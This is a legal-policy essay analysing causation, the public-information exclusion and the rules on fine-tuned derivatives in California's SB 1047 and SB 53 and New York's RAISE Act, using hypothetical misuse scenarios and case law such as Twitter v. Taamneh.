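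California courts go further in asbestos cases. A worker may have breathed fibres from many companies' products, and medical science cannot determine whose fibres made him ill. In a decision quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims*, the court rejected a manufacturer's argument that such a worker must prove he would not have developed cancer without its product. This precedent would be useful if an attacker had used five models and destroyed his records. It would apply less well if the records survived, because the rule exists for cases where nobody can obtain the evidence, and a chat log may contain each model's exact answers.

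The more common case would be an attacker who uses one model when another would have served him equally well. The exception for simultaneous causes does not apply, because the unused model was not operating at the time. Read literally, the but-for test then excuses the developer whose model he used, and it would have excused the other developer if he had chosen the other model.

A court would probably have rejected the argument that a rival's model would have given the same help. A shop that illegally sold a murderer his gun would get little sympathy for saying that the shop across the road would have sold him one too. The text of SB 1047 also counts against the argument, because its exclusion for public information did not treat other covered models as public sources. It would be strange to exclude rival models from that comparison but consider them when deciding whether a model "materially"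 enabled the harm. The rival's model would have been more relevant before release, when a developer had to judge whether its own model posed an unreasonable risk. A second dangerous model adds less risk than the first, and a developer could reasonably have used that point to argue that its risk was not unreasonable, without relying on the causal link.

### "Substantial assistance" in *Twitter v. Taamneh*

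A company whose product helps a terrorist is a closer comparison than fires or asbestos. In January 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that makes a person liable for an act of international terrorism if he "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies had let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms for years and had spread its videos through their recommendation algorithms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

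The statute told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had kept the books and handled the sale of the stolen goods, and the court held her liable for the killing although she was not there and may not have known about it. *Halberstam* lists six factors for deciding whether assistance is substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of assistance, whether the helper was present, her relation to the wrongdoer, her state of mind, and how long the assistance lasted. The Supreme Court treated these as guides to whether the defendant had consciously and culpably taken part in the wrong. Courts weigh help against knowledge, so someone who gives direct and extraordinary help may be liable on less evidence of intent than someone who gives little.

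Most of this analysis does not carry over to SB 1047. The Supreme Court criticised the appeal court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS, when it should have considered whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack. Under "materially enabled", the main issue is the model's value to the attacker, and the phrase does not require the developer to know that the attacker exists. Of the *Halberstam* factors, only the amount and duration of assistance, and perhaps the nature of the act, would help a court judge whether a model had materially enabled a harm, because the others concern blame.

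The court's requirement of a link to a particular attack carries over better. The family never alleged that the gunman had used Facebook, YouTube or Twitter, or that ISIS had used them to plan the Reina attack, and general support for ISIS was not enough. SB 1047's definition similarly required the model to enable the harm itself. If the chemist had used a model six years earlier to pass his university exams, it would have helped make him a chemist, but it would be a stretch to say that it had materially enabled the attack. Calvin's summary blurs this distinction by describing a model that "materially enabled the malicious actor".

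The court also compared social media to telephones. Phone companies do not aid and abet drug dealers, it reasoned, even if conference calls make a sale easier. This would be a good argument for a developer whose model had only tidied the chemist's spreadsheets, but a weaker one if the model had explained how to make the gas, because the platforms carried messages that ISIS had written, while a model composes its own answers. The court allowed that someone who provides routine services in an unusual way, or who sells "such dangerous wares" to a terrorist group, might be liable, and cited a 1943 case about a drug company that mailed a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice needed.

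Copyright law has since moved the same way. Under an older test, a company that materially contributed to other people's infringement could be liable for it. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a notice from an association of intellectual property lawyers, the majority limited such liability to companies that intend their service to be used for infringement. Justice Sotomayor would have kept the material-contribution test. A developer could cite both cases as signs that judges distrust liability for help alone. But neither case involved a statute that defined the link in terms of help alone. SB 1047 did define it that way, and courts would have had to apply its wording.

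### New York's rule on intervening human actors

New York's legislature used the same phrase in the RAISE Act as first passed, and added detail that SB 1047 had left to the courts. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer "caused or materially enabled" by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The phrase applies directly to the developer's conduct, so New York needed no separate exclusion for harms that the developer had not enabled. The harm also had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model committing what would be a serious crime with "no meaningful human intervention". The definition apparently excluded a city blackout caused by a human hacker using a model's instructions, which SB 1047 expressly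 covered.

The definition closes with a rule on harms that an "intervening human actor" inflicts. Such a harm does not count as a result of the developer's activities unless all of these conditions hold:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The human actor's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

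*New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a client summary by the law firm Hunton, describes the rest of the definition but omits this rule, even though the rule applies to every attack in which a person makes or uses the weapon.

The chemist's case shows how much changed when "substantial factor" replaced the uncertain word "materially" for this purpose. If New York's courts had understood the term as California's do, the attacker who saved $40,000 would have fallen outside the definition, and the one who attacked in June would still have raised the question of what counts as the same harm. Courts could no longer have applied the looser reading, under which any more-than-trivial help is enough, to a human attacker.

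The word "probable" makes the foreseeability condition harder to apply. Even a very dangerous model might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a massacre, so the massacre would not be a probable consequence of releasing it. Read this way, the rule excludes almost every weapons attack, and the law's ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm would hardly ever apply to them. A court would have had good reason to avoid this result, and could have held that the attempted misuse must be probable but its success need not be. If a hundred million people use a model, a few of them will quite probably ask it for help with weapons. A chemist who asked for help in plain language would then be foreseeable, though one who found a wholly new way to misuse the model might not be.

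Preventability depends on what the developer could have done. If a standard filter would have caught the chemist's questions, the condition is met. If he split his project into hundreds of innocent questions about industrial chemistry, the developer could argue that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped him. "Mitigated" is slightly easier to satisfy, since it requires only that a safeguard would have reduced the effect of his conduct.

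This condition makes more sense after an attack, when a court has a particular attacker and a particular missing safeguard to consider, than in a ban that applies before release. Suppose a developer has installed every reasonable safeguard and its model still gives dangerous help to determined users. No further reasonable measure could have prevented those users' attacks, so the attacks are not critical harms and the ban does not apply. As a result, a model that nobody knows how to make safe would have been the easiest to release. The most likely way to avoid this would have been to treat withholding the model, or restricting who can use it, as a "safety protocol" or a security measure, but the text doesn't specify whether a court could do that.

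SB 1047 had no such gap because its definition never required that anyone could have prevented the harm. New York's version gave developers a much clearer answer to the objection that they would have to pay for crimes they could not stop, and it expressly preserved their right to argue that another person was responsible. The New York legislature replaced this definition in March 2026, before enforcement began, so courts will probably never settle what it meant.

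### Vagueness and the toolmaker's objection

Critics of SB 1047 objected that its causal wording held developers responsible for their users' crimes. In a letter quoted by Platformer, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do with their products", and that trying to certify outcomes could undermine users' privacy. They were responding to the text before the August amendments, which still said "enabled" and required "reasonable assurance", but their objection also applies to the amended wording. A model that can explain chemistry to students can also explain it to a chemist planning an attack, and the developer may only be able to tell them apart by monitoring what they do.

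The sponsors replied that the law already works this way. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, tort law already made developers liable if they did not take reasonable care, and the bill was clearer. The reply is right in principle. A company can be negligent for making a foreseeable crime easier, and no general rule excuses toolmakers. Gun manufacturers have unusual protection because Congress passed a statute for them. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) reports that this statute defeated Mexico's lawsuit over guns that reached its criminals. Justice Kagan wrote that Mexico was faulting the industry for "practices that legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (quoted in Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, 2025). AI developers had no such statute in 2024, and by passing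 SB 1047 a legislature would have chosen to prohibit some of their practices.

SB 1047 assigned blame through the developer's duties rather than through the causal link. In *Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court worried that ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods, so it required culpable participation. SB 1047 addressed the same worry by requiring reasonable care and prohibiting only unreasonable risks. A developer whose model had materially enabled a massacre would not have broken the law for that reason alone. The attorney general would still have had to show that the developer had failed in one of its duties, and the bill's largest fines required a further link between that failure and the harm. Most toolmakers would pass such a test easily, because ordinary tools such as hammers pose a negligible risk of enabling a mass-casualty event.

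Even so, SB 1047 would have gone further than ordinary negligence law. Negligence suits normally follow an injury, whereas the bill would have let the state seek an injunction against a release before anybody was hurt. Its ban on release also depended on whether the risk was unreasonable and did not mention whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so on a strict reading, a careful developer that had misjudged its model could have violated it. The bill's definition also did not include the foreseeability rules that protect defendants in tort cases. A court might have read them into "caused", but they fit awkwardly with "enabled".

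The complaint about vagueness is partly right, too. Supporters pointed out that American law is full of vague terms. "Reasonable care" means whatever judges and juries decide it means in context, as thezvi puts it, and the alternatives are strict liability or a government checklist. The California Supreme Court was no more precise about "substantial factor" in *Rutherford*, repeating an old remark that it is "neither possible nor desirable to reduce it to any lower terms". But juries have applied that term to thousands of accidents, and lawyers can predict fairly well what they will do with it. "Materially enabled" does not appear in California's standard instruction on causation, and the sponsors gave two explanations of it that lead to different answers about the chemist. A jury can apply an imprecise term because it is considering one attacker and one set of facts, but a developer would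 have had to apply "materially enabled" before release, without knowing who the attackers would be.

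## The exclusion for publicly accessible information

Much of the information in AI models comes from public web pages and books, so an attacker could have read some of a model's answers elsewhere. Under an exclusion in both SB 1047 and SB 53, a developer doesn't have to count a harm or risk that comes from information the public could already get.

The exclusion overlaps with the phrase "materially enabled", but it depends on what information was available, whereas material enablement depends largely on what the attacker would have done without the model. The chemist who could have worked everything out in a library, but would have given up, may well have been enabled by the model. The developer could still have relied on the exclusion, because the information was in the library.

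Conversely, if a chemistry professor asks a model for something that only professors know how to find, SB 1047's exclusion would not apply, because an ordinary person could not have obtained it. The developer would instead have to argue that the model gave the professor nothing he didn't already have.

### The wording in California and New York

The exclusion in the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 differs in almost every element from the one in the enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

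| Element | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer may leave out | a harm that the information "caused or materially enabled" | a "foreseeable and material risk" from the information |
| How public the information must be | "reasonably publicly accessible" | "publicly accessible" |
| Who must be able to get it | "an ordinary person" | not stated |
| In what form | not stated | "in a substantially similar form" |
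| Where else it must be available | "sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative" | "a source other than a foundation model" |

Neither text defines "information" or "publicly accessible". A journal article behind a paywall is presumably public because anyone can buy it, while a database open only to licensed laboratories presumably is not. The word "reasonably" would have let a court disregard a file on a hidden, invitation-only forum that takes weeks to reach. SB 53 lacks that word, so a developer could argue that any page the public can open is publicly accessible, however obscure it is.

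Both texts also use the present tense, which can't be taken literally after an attack, because news reports would soon make the attacker's method public. The sensible reading is that the exclusion covers only information that was publicly accessible when the model provided it.

Misjudging the exclusion has milder consequences for a developer under SB 53 than it would have had under SB 1047. The developer might leave a risk out of the assessments it has to summarise for the public, but SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith. Under SB 1047, the same mistake could have led a developer to release a model the bill prohibited it from releasing.

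New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, had no such exclusion. In AGORA's copy, the definition of critical harm lists the harms and then immediately gives the rule on intervening human actors. A developer whose model had repeated the contents of a library book to an attacker would have had to argue that the developer's activities were not a substantial factor in the attack. That would have been easy to argue if the attacker already owned the book, but much harder if he would never have found it without the model.

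### Why legislators added the exclusion to SB 53

The exclusion was a late addition to SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists it among the changes made since the committee first approved the bill, all of them "to address opposition concerns". The list also includes exemptions for lawful federal activity and for falls in share prices. The committee doesn't identify who asked for the exclusion.

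None of the letters, as printed in a second legislative analysis from that month, *SB 53* (2025), argues for excluding public information. Anthropic wrote in support of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless amended, mainly because it neglected risky models from small companies, gave too little weight to the firms that modify models, and imposed steep penalties.

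The committee gives a better reason when it discusses the definition as a whole. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group recommended that legislators focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. Excluding information that a search engine would find is an obvious way to apply that advice. The sponsors of SB 1047 had explained their exclusion similarly a year earlier. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill covered only marginal risks, not weapons "cookbooks that are easily googleable".

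The committee then contrasts a search engine, which might point someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a frontier model, which can synthesise that information and guide that person through making a new one. Courts often consult committee reports when a statute is unclear, and this passage suggests that legislators saw synthesis and guidance as the new danger. It would be odd, then, to treat a synthesis as public information merely because its sources were public. This evidence is not conclusive, because the committee was explaining the definition, not the exclusion.

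### Whether other AI models count as public sources

SB 1047 excluded only covered models and their derivatives as sources of publicly accessible information, so answers from any model below the bill's size or cost threshold could count as public. As with the bill's earlier baseline, those models probably included every chatbot on the market in mid-2024.

The exclusion would have mattered most for open-weight models. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back, and other people can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If only a specialist could do that, an ordinary person might not have had reasonable access to the answers. But once somebody had put an unrestricted copy on a website, any visitor could have gotten the answers.

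A drafting oddity might have widened the baseline further. In AGORA's text of SB 1047, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that a hobbyist fine-tuned for $5,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Its answers could therefore have counted as a public source, even though nearly all its knowledge came from a covered model. A court would probably have treated this as a mistake.

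The exclusion also left unclear whether information is "accessible" when a model could produce it but nobody has yet asked it to. Two users argued about this in *What prevents SB 1047 from triggering on deep fake porn*, a 2024 forum discussion. RobertM thought the exclusion clearly applied to information from models the bill didn't cover, if many ordinary people use them. ChristianKl replied that a fake image of a particular person doesn't become accessible just because some model could make it on request. RobertM objected that almost no interesting output would then count as accessible, since hardly any of it exists beforehand. ChristianKl then distinguished restating existing knowledge, as in a book summary, from creating something new.

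His distinction works well for fake images, because the harm comes from the new image itself. It is less helpful for technical advice, where a new design may follow closely from published principles and it is hard to say where restating them ends and inventing begins.

SB 53 avoids most of this by disqualifying every foundation model as a public source. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The definition has no minimum size, so even a small free chatbot that runs on a phone is disqualified. A specialised program trained only on, say, protein structures is not a foundation model, so its output can count if the public has access to it.

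Chatbots' answers also end up on web pages, and the word "source" is ambiguous in such cases. If it means the place where a reader finds something, a developer could point to a web page that a chatbot wrote. The developer could even enlarge the baseline by publishing its own model's dangerous answers. One commenter on SB 1047 suggested making such knowledge public on purpose so that the exclusion would cover it. If "source" means the origin of the information, text from a foundation model still counts as the model's wherever someone posts it. A court would have good reason to prefer this second meaning, because the first gives people an incentive to spread the dangerous information that the law addresses. But the second would often be difficult to apply, since nobody may know who or what wrote a page.

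The argument for counting information from other models as publicly accessible is that the danger depends on what people can get. If a free open-weight model already explains something, preventing a new model from giving the same explanation protects hardly anyone.

The argument against including other models in the baseline is that the baseline then rises with every release. Suppose a novice with a search engine can answer 20 out of 100 laboratory questions correctly, and four successive models raise the score to 30, 40, 50 and 60. Each model adds only 10 correct answers to the previous score, which may never look alarming, but the novice with the fourth model answers 40 more questions correctly than with the search engine. SB 1047 would have limited this effect by leaving covered models out of the baseline, though models too cheap to be covered would still have raised it.

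Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models is stronger than his veto message made it, because SB 1047 could also have excused a larger model for giving the same answers as a small one. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might eventually pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation might then be necessary. SB 53's exclusion at least prevents those models from weakening the duties of the companies the bill does regulate.

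Whether the exclusion should cover information available from rival models also depends on what the law requires. SB 1047 could have blocked a release, which is a severe consequence if the same answers are already available for free. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a developer that has to disregard rival models must describe a risk that its competitors share. This is a small burden, and the description is useful to the state. If every company could leave out whatever a rival's model also provides, a danger common to all of them might not appear in anyone's report. The SB 53 rule is therefore better suited to a disclosure law, although a developer may still point to rival models to argue that its own model did not "materially contribute".

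### The dispute over the "ordinary person"

Supporters of SB 1047 often told critics that the bill didn't cover harms from public information. In an online discussion in 2024, one critic replied that this was only partly true, because the exclusion covered only information accessible to an ordinary person. He understood the ordinary person of tort law to be someone who knows that ice makes roads slippery but not much about computers. On his reading, a developer could be liable for harms from information that was public but not accessible to such a person.

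A defender of the bill answered that the exclusion covered information an ordinary person could access, whether or not he already knew it. Chatbots that the bill did not cover could already explain most of what had been published, so nearly all of it was accessible. On this view, a developer had to worry only if the harm depended on new intellectual work by its model. Another participant conceded that the exclusion might not apply to a model that explained jargon the attacker could not understand. But the developer could still have argued that the attack would have happened anyway, for example because the attacker could cheaply have hired an unscrupulous expert.

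The critic also thought the rule unfair. If a gifted teacher puts biology lectures on YouTube and one of thousands of viewers uses them to build a weapon, nobody holds the teacher liable. He saw no reason to treat the maker of an equally good AI teacher differently. The defender replied that a chatbot is more like a private tutor. If a tutor had coached a student through a weapons project, the police would want to know whether the tutor was an accomplice. He added that he knew of no case in which lay people had carried out a large attack with such a weapon after only watching videos, and he doubted that they had ever done so without expert help on the hard parts.

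The phrase "by an ordinary person" narrows the exclusion. If the legislature had cared only about whether people could open the page, "publicly accessible" would have been enough. It probably added the phrase to require that an ordinary person be able to make some use of the information. On that reading, a paper that only virologists can follow would not qualify on its own.

How much this matters depends on how good the uncovered models are. If a free one explains the paper well, an ordinary person can use the paper. The exclusion would therefore have been fairly narrow without good free chatbots, and would have widened as they improved, without any change to its wording.

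Another commenter wanted to exclude anything a human expert could provide, at least for cyberattacks, because an ordinary person can't write a computer virus. He worried that the bill would otherwise outlaw any competent coding model whose safeguards users could get around, and he thought companies should fix their software instead. His proposal would have removed most of the bill's effect on misuse, because skilled attackers can already do much of what experts can, and one of the main dangers is that a model might give an amateur the same ability.

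SB 53 doesn't refer to an ordinary person, so this dispute doesn't arise under it. A specialist paper counts as publicly accessible even if no novice can understand it. The developer must instead show that the public version is substantially similar in form to what the model wrote.

### What counts as information

Both exclusions apply only to "information" that a model "outputs". In both texts, the definition of AI refers to outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Those outputs must include actions, so information is only one kind of output. The table shows how the exclusions would probably apply to several kinds of help from a model.

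| What the model does | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a clear public web page | Excluded | Excluded |
| Assembles facts from many papers | Excluded if an ordinary person, perhaps using an uncovered model, could reasonably do the same | Not excluded unless someone has published a similar synthesis |
| Quotes a specialist paper | Excluded if "accessible" means obtainable; doubtful if it means usable | Excluded |
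| Explains the paper to a novice | Excluded if a public guide or an uncovered model does it as well | Not excluded unless a similar explanation is public |
| Diagnoses a user's failed attempt | Doubtful, unless an uncovered model could do the same | Probably not excluded |
| Acts on the user's behalf | Not information | Not information |

A model might read 300 workshop manuals, each describing a different old car, and report that a bracket from one car fits another. Every measurement is public, so on ChristianKl's view the answer may contain nothing new, but the useful part is the match, which nobody has published. A person could in theory read all the manuals but could hardly do so "reasonably", and that word supports counting the synthesis as the model's own contribution. SB 53 leads to the same result more directly, because 300 manuals are not similar in form to one answer. A developer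 might also have to find a single "source" containing the match, although courts usually read a singular noun in a statute as including the plural.

The exclusion is harder to apply to troubleshooting. Suppose a baker sends a model a photograph of a flat loaf and describes what she did, and the model concludes that her kitchen was too cold. Baking books explain that dough rises slowly in the cold, but they don't diagnose her loaf. If the exclusion required the exact answer to exist already, it would never apply to advice about a particular person's problem, but if the general principle were enough, it would apply to nearly all such advice, including advice that people pay experts for. SB 53's reference to form suggests a middle course, in which a printed list of common baking faults might be substantially similar to a one-line diagnosis but not to an hour of questions and corrections.

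An agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by using software, is acting rather than only providing information when it orders equipment or breaks into a server, even if it learned how from a public manual. A developer could argue that a language model only produces text, so even a command to a computer is information, but this reading would make the word "information" pointless. Both texts also separate advice from action elsewhere. SB 1047 refers to a model "conducting" a cyberattack or providing instructions for one, and SB 53 distinguishes a model that provides "expert-level assistance" from one that engages in conduct itself.

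How the exclusion applies to computer code depends on where the code came from and who runs it. A program that the model copies from a public website is clearly information. If the model writes a new program and the user runs it, the output is still information, but the developer would need to show that something equivalent was already public. If the model runs the program itself, the exclusion no longer helps the developer.

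Real attackers would probably get several kinds of help at once, and neither text explains how to treat the mixture. The most sensible method would be to exclude the public information and ask whether the remaining help meets the causal test. Otherwise, a developer could avoid responsibility by showing that part of what its model provided was in a library, or one unpublished detail could make the developer responsible for everything the attacker had read.

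### A worked example with two software flaws

Hundreds of hospitals use the same scheduling program. In March a researcher publishes a flaw that lets strangers see the names of staff accounts. In May another researcher publishes a flaw that lets anyone who knows an account's name reset its password. The program's maker rates both as minor, and many hospitals don't install the fixes. A user asks a frontier model about the program's weaknesses and learns from its answer that the two flaws together let a stranger into any account. The answer includes precise instructions, which he uses to shut down the hospitals, causing $1.2 billion of damage.

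Under SB 1047, an attack that needed only one of the flaws would have been excluded, because each bulletin was accessible to an ordinary person. It is less clear whether an attack that combined the flaws would have been excluded. Anyone who had read both bulletins might have seen the connection, but an ordinary person would have had to pick those two out of thousands.

The developer's best evidence would have been that a smaller model, not covered by the bill, gave the same answer to the same general question. That would show the information was accessible from another source. The evidence would be much weaker if the smaller model connected the two bulletins only after a tester provided them, because an ordinary person wouldn't know which bulletins to provide. A careful developer would have run this test before release and kept the result, since by the time of a lawsuit the smaller model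 might have been updated or trained on reports of the attack.

Under SB 53's exclusion, the smaller model's answer does not count because that model is also a foundation model. The developer would need something like a security blog that had described the combination before its own model gave the answer. The blog would be enough even if it was written for specialists and no ordinary person could follow it.

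The exclusion in SB 53 would almost never decide a case about hacking, because the law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a user carries out himself falls outside the definition, wherever he learned the method. If the model acts alone, the harm comes from its own conduct, and the public availability of the method is no excuse. The exclusion matters mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because SB 53 counts a model's assistance with these even when a person does the rest.

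## Fine-tuned copies and models combined with other software

If a developer has published a model's parameters, an attacker can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing his requests, or connect it to programs that let it act. The harm then comes from something the developer did not make and may never have seen. SB 1047 addressed this by defining a category for copies of a covered model, the "covered model derivative", and setting a threshold at which responsibility for a copy passed to whoever had modified it.

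### When the modifier became the developer

Under the California Legislature's final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. It had the same duties to test, install safeguards and hire auditors as a company that trained a model from scratch. Anyone who modified a model but stayed under the threshold had no duties. The original developer had to account for these modified copies when it judged the risks of its own model.

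Calvin explained that people who modified a model would acquire duties only if their own work reached the threshold. Several parties often modify an open-weight model in turn, and a start-up may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. Calvin expected the common law to deal with anyone who split a large fine-tuning run among several people to stay under the threshold. The bill's definition of a "person" would have helped, because it included a "group of persons acting in concert".

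Before June 2024, a copy stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 2.5 × 10^25, close to the later fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the old rule would have required 2.5 × 10^26, while the fixed threshold is 3 percent of the original computing power. Under the final text, responsibility for the largest models would therefore have passed to modifiers after much less fine-tuning.

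### Four kinds of copy

The final definition of a covered model derivative included:

- an unmodified copy, such as one that a thief takes from a company's server;
- a copy that someone has changed after training without fine-tuning it, for example by giving it a web browser or removing a filter;
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million;
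- a copy that someone has combined with other software, such as a coding assistant built on the model.

The June amendments needed the entry for unmodified copies to close a loophole. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties, even if the original developer still owned them. The California Assembly's privacy committee pointed out that a developer could have trained a model, copied it onto other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The amended bill made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

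A developer's duties for a copy depended partly on who controlled it. The duties on cybersecurity, shutdown and incident reporting covered only derivatives under the developer's control. The duties to test and to install safeguards, and the ban on release, had no such limit. A developer that published its parameters would not have had to shut down a stranger's copy, but it would have had to consider what others might do with the parameters before publishing them.

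### The gap for cheap fine-tuning

The clause on fine-tuned copies set a maximum amount of computing power and a minimum cost. Read literally, these conditions left many copies in neither of the bill's categories.

| Fine-tuning run | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model; the modifier is its developer | Neither a covered model nor a derivative |
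| Fewer operations | Derivative; the original developer must allow for it | Neither a covered model nor a derivative |

The hobbyist's $5,000 copy, whose answers might have counted as a public source of information, belongs in the right-hand column. So does almost anything a small company would make.

The category of fine-tuned derivatives was also very narrow. A fine-tuned copy qualified only if the run cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill's main threshold, 10^26 operations costing $100 million, implies that $10 million buys 10^25 operations. At that price, the run had to use between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. If computing became two-thirds cheaper, $10 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and no fine-tuned copy could meet both conditions. From 2027 a state agency could have adjusted the limit on computing power, but not the cost.

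The June wording had no such gap. Its clause on fine-tuned copies contained only the limit on computing power, so every copy below the limit was a derivative. In August, legislators added the $10 million figure to both that clause and the definition of a covered model. Calvin says the figure protected people who do small fine-tuning runs, because someone who spent less could never count as a developer. That explains the figure in the definition of a covered model but not in the clause on fine-tuned copies, because people who made derivatives had no duties anyway, and the label mattered only to the original developer. A deliberate choice would also be hard to understand, since the original developer would have had to allow for expensive modifications but not for the cheap ones that far more people can afford. The drafters most likely copied the phrase from one definition into the other without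 noticing its effect.

The clause was easy to misread. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reported that fine-tuned derivatives had to use "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, but the clause's wording was "not exceeding". Under the blog's version, a model fine-tuned with that many operations would have been both a derivative and a new covered model.

Calvin's overview doesn't address who would be responsible for a cheap fine-tune, but the bill offers several possible answers, the most direct of which is in its testing duties. A developer's protocol had to describe how its tests assessed "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. The protocol also had to address the possibility that someone could use the model to make modifications that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. So a developer could not have ignored cheap fine-tuning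 in its tests just because the bill had no name for the resulting copy.

Harm done with a fine-tuned copy could also meet the definition of critical harm because of the original model's role. An attacker who fine-tunes a model for $5,000 has to start with the original or an unmodified copy, and the bill covered both. If most of the dangerous ability came from the original, the original materially enabled the attack, however the bill classified the altered version. The phrase "materially enabled" does not require the model to be the last step in causing the harm. A court would probably have adopted this reading.

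Two further arguments would fill the gap, but either would make the clause on fine-tuned copies pointless, and courts avoid readings that do that. The first is that an altered copy is itself a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, because its parameters still carry the original training. The second is that an altered copy is nearly always a copy "combined with other software", since people run models inside programs, and that part of the definition had no minimum cost.

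The gap would have been most awkward when the original developer did the fine-tuning. The ban applied to using or releasing a covered model or a derivative. Suppose a company trains a dangerous model, fine-tunes it for $2 million and releases only the fine-tuned version. Under a literal reading, it has released neither a covered model nor a derivative. This is the same loophole as the one for copies, except that the company must also pay for a short training run. A court would almost certainly have rejected this reading, most simply by treating the developer's own fine-tuning as the last stage of training the covered model.

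### The committee's doubt about the threshold

The Assembly committee was more concerned about the size of the threshold than about who fell between the definitions. The original developer remained responsible for a modified copy until someone had used nearly a third as much computing power on it as went into the original. The committee thought it "not clear that this is possible".

Its evidence was a comparison of token counts (tokens are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI claimed that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. By these figures, the original training used about 65 million times as many tokens as the fine-tuning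 needed to begin changing a model's behaviour.

The ratio is striking, but a change in behaviour can be harmless, such as a change in tone. A hundred examples might also teach a model to stop refusing certain requests, which is dangerous if the model already knows the answers, but they can't teach it a scientific field. The figures suggest that a tiny run can release an ability the model already has, which the developer can test for, but they are poor evidence that such a run can create a new one. The committee also said the developer was responsible for "guaranteeing" safety, which no version of the bill required.

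Lowering the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. If 200,000 tokens had been enough to make someone a developer, students and start-ups would have needed safety protocols and annual audits. The threshold determined both how much change the original developer should anticipate and how large a modifier had to be before the state regulated it, and there is no reason one number should be right for both. To address this, the committee let a state body revise the thresholds from 2027, expecting research to show how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

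### Models combined with other software

The bill counted a copy combined with other software as a derivative, so it needed a way to exclude harms in which the model played no part. For example, a water company might connect its control program to a covered model that writes the staff newsletter. If the control program then opened the wrong valve and flooded a town, the combined product would have caused the flood even though the model had nothing to do with it. The definition of critical harm excluded such cases, provided that the model did not "materially contribute" to the other software's ability to do the damage.

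If the model had planned the pumping schedule, the exclusion wouldn't have applied. A developer could test this by running the software without the model, or with a much weaker one, and checking whether the software could still do the damage.

Some combinations are harder to judge because each component needs the other. For example, a covered model might turn a beginner's plain English into commands for a specialised design program that otherwise only trained engineers can operate. The program has all the technical ability, but whether it can enable a harm depends on who can use it, and the model has greatly enlarged that group. On the better reading, the model has therefore materially contributed to the harm.

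The wording works badly when the model is the dangerous component and the software is ordinary. If a model plans a fraud and sends the messages through a normal email program, it hasn't improved the program's ability to send messages. A developer could have argued that the exclusion therefore applied, even though the model planned the whole fraud. A court would probably have replied that the program's ability to cause this harm came entirely from the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) avoids this problem because its exclusion for software combinations applies if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", so the other software's ability no longer matters.

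### A safe model that someone else makes dangerous

The August amendments also added the exclusion for harms that the developer's own conduct had not enabled. Calvin gives the example of a safe model that a bad actor makes dangerous. In that example, the developer is excused only if the bad actor could have caused the harm just as easily without the model, and few attackers could. But the principle may cover more cases when applied to fine-tuning than his example does.

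Suppose a criminal steals a confidential manual and trains a covered model to recite it and answer questions about it. The dangerous knowledge comes from the manual, and the covered model supplies only fluent language, which much smaller models can also produce. The developer could show this by training a small model on the same manual and comparing the answers. If the small model did as well, the covered model probably did not materially enable any resulting harm.

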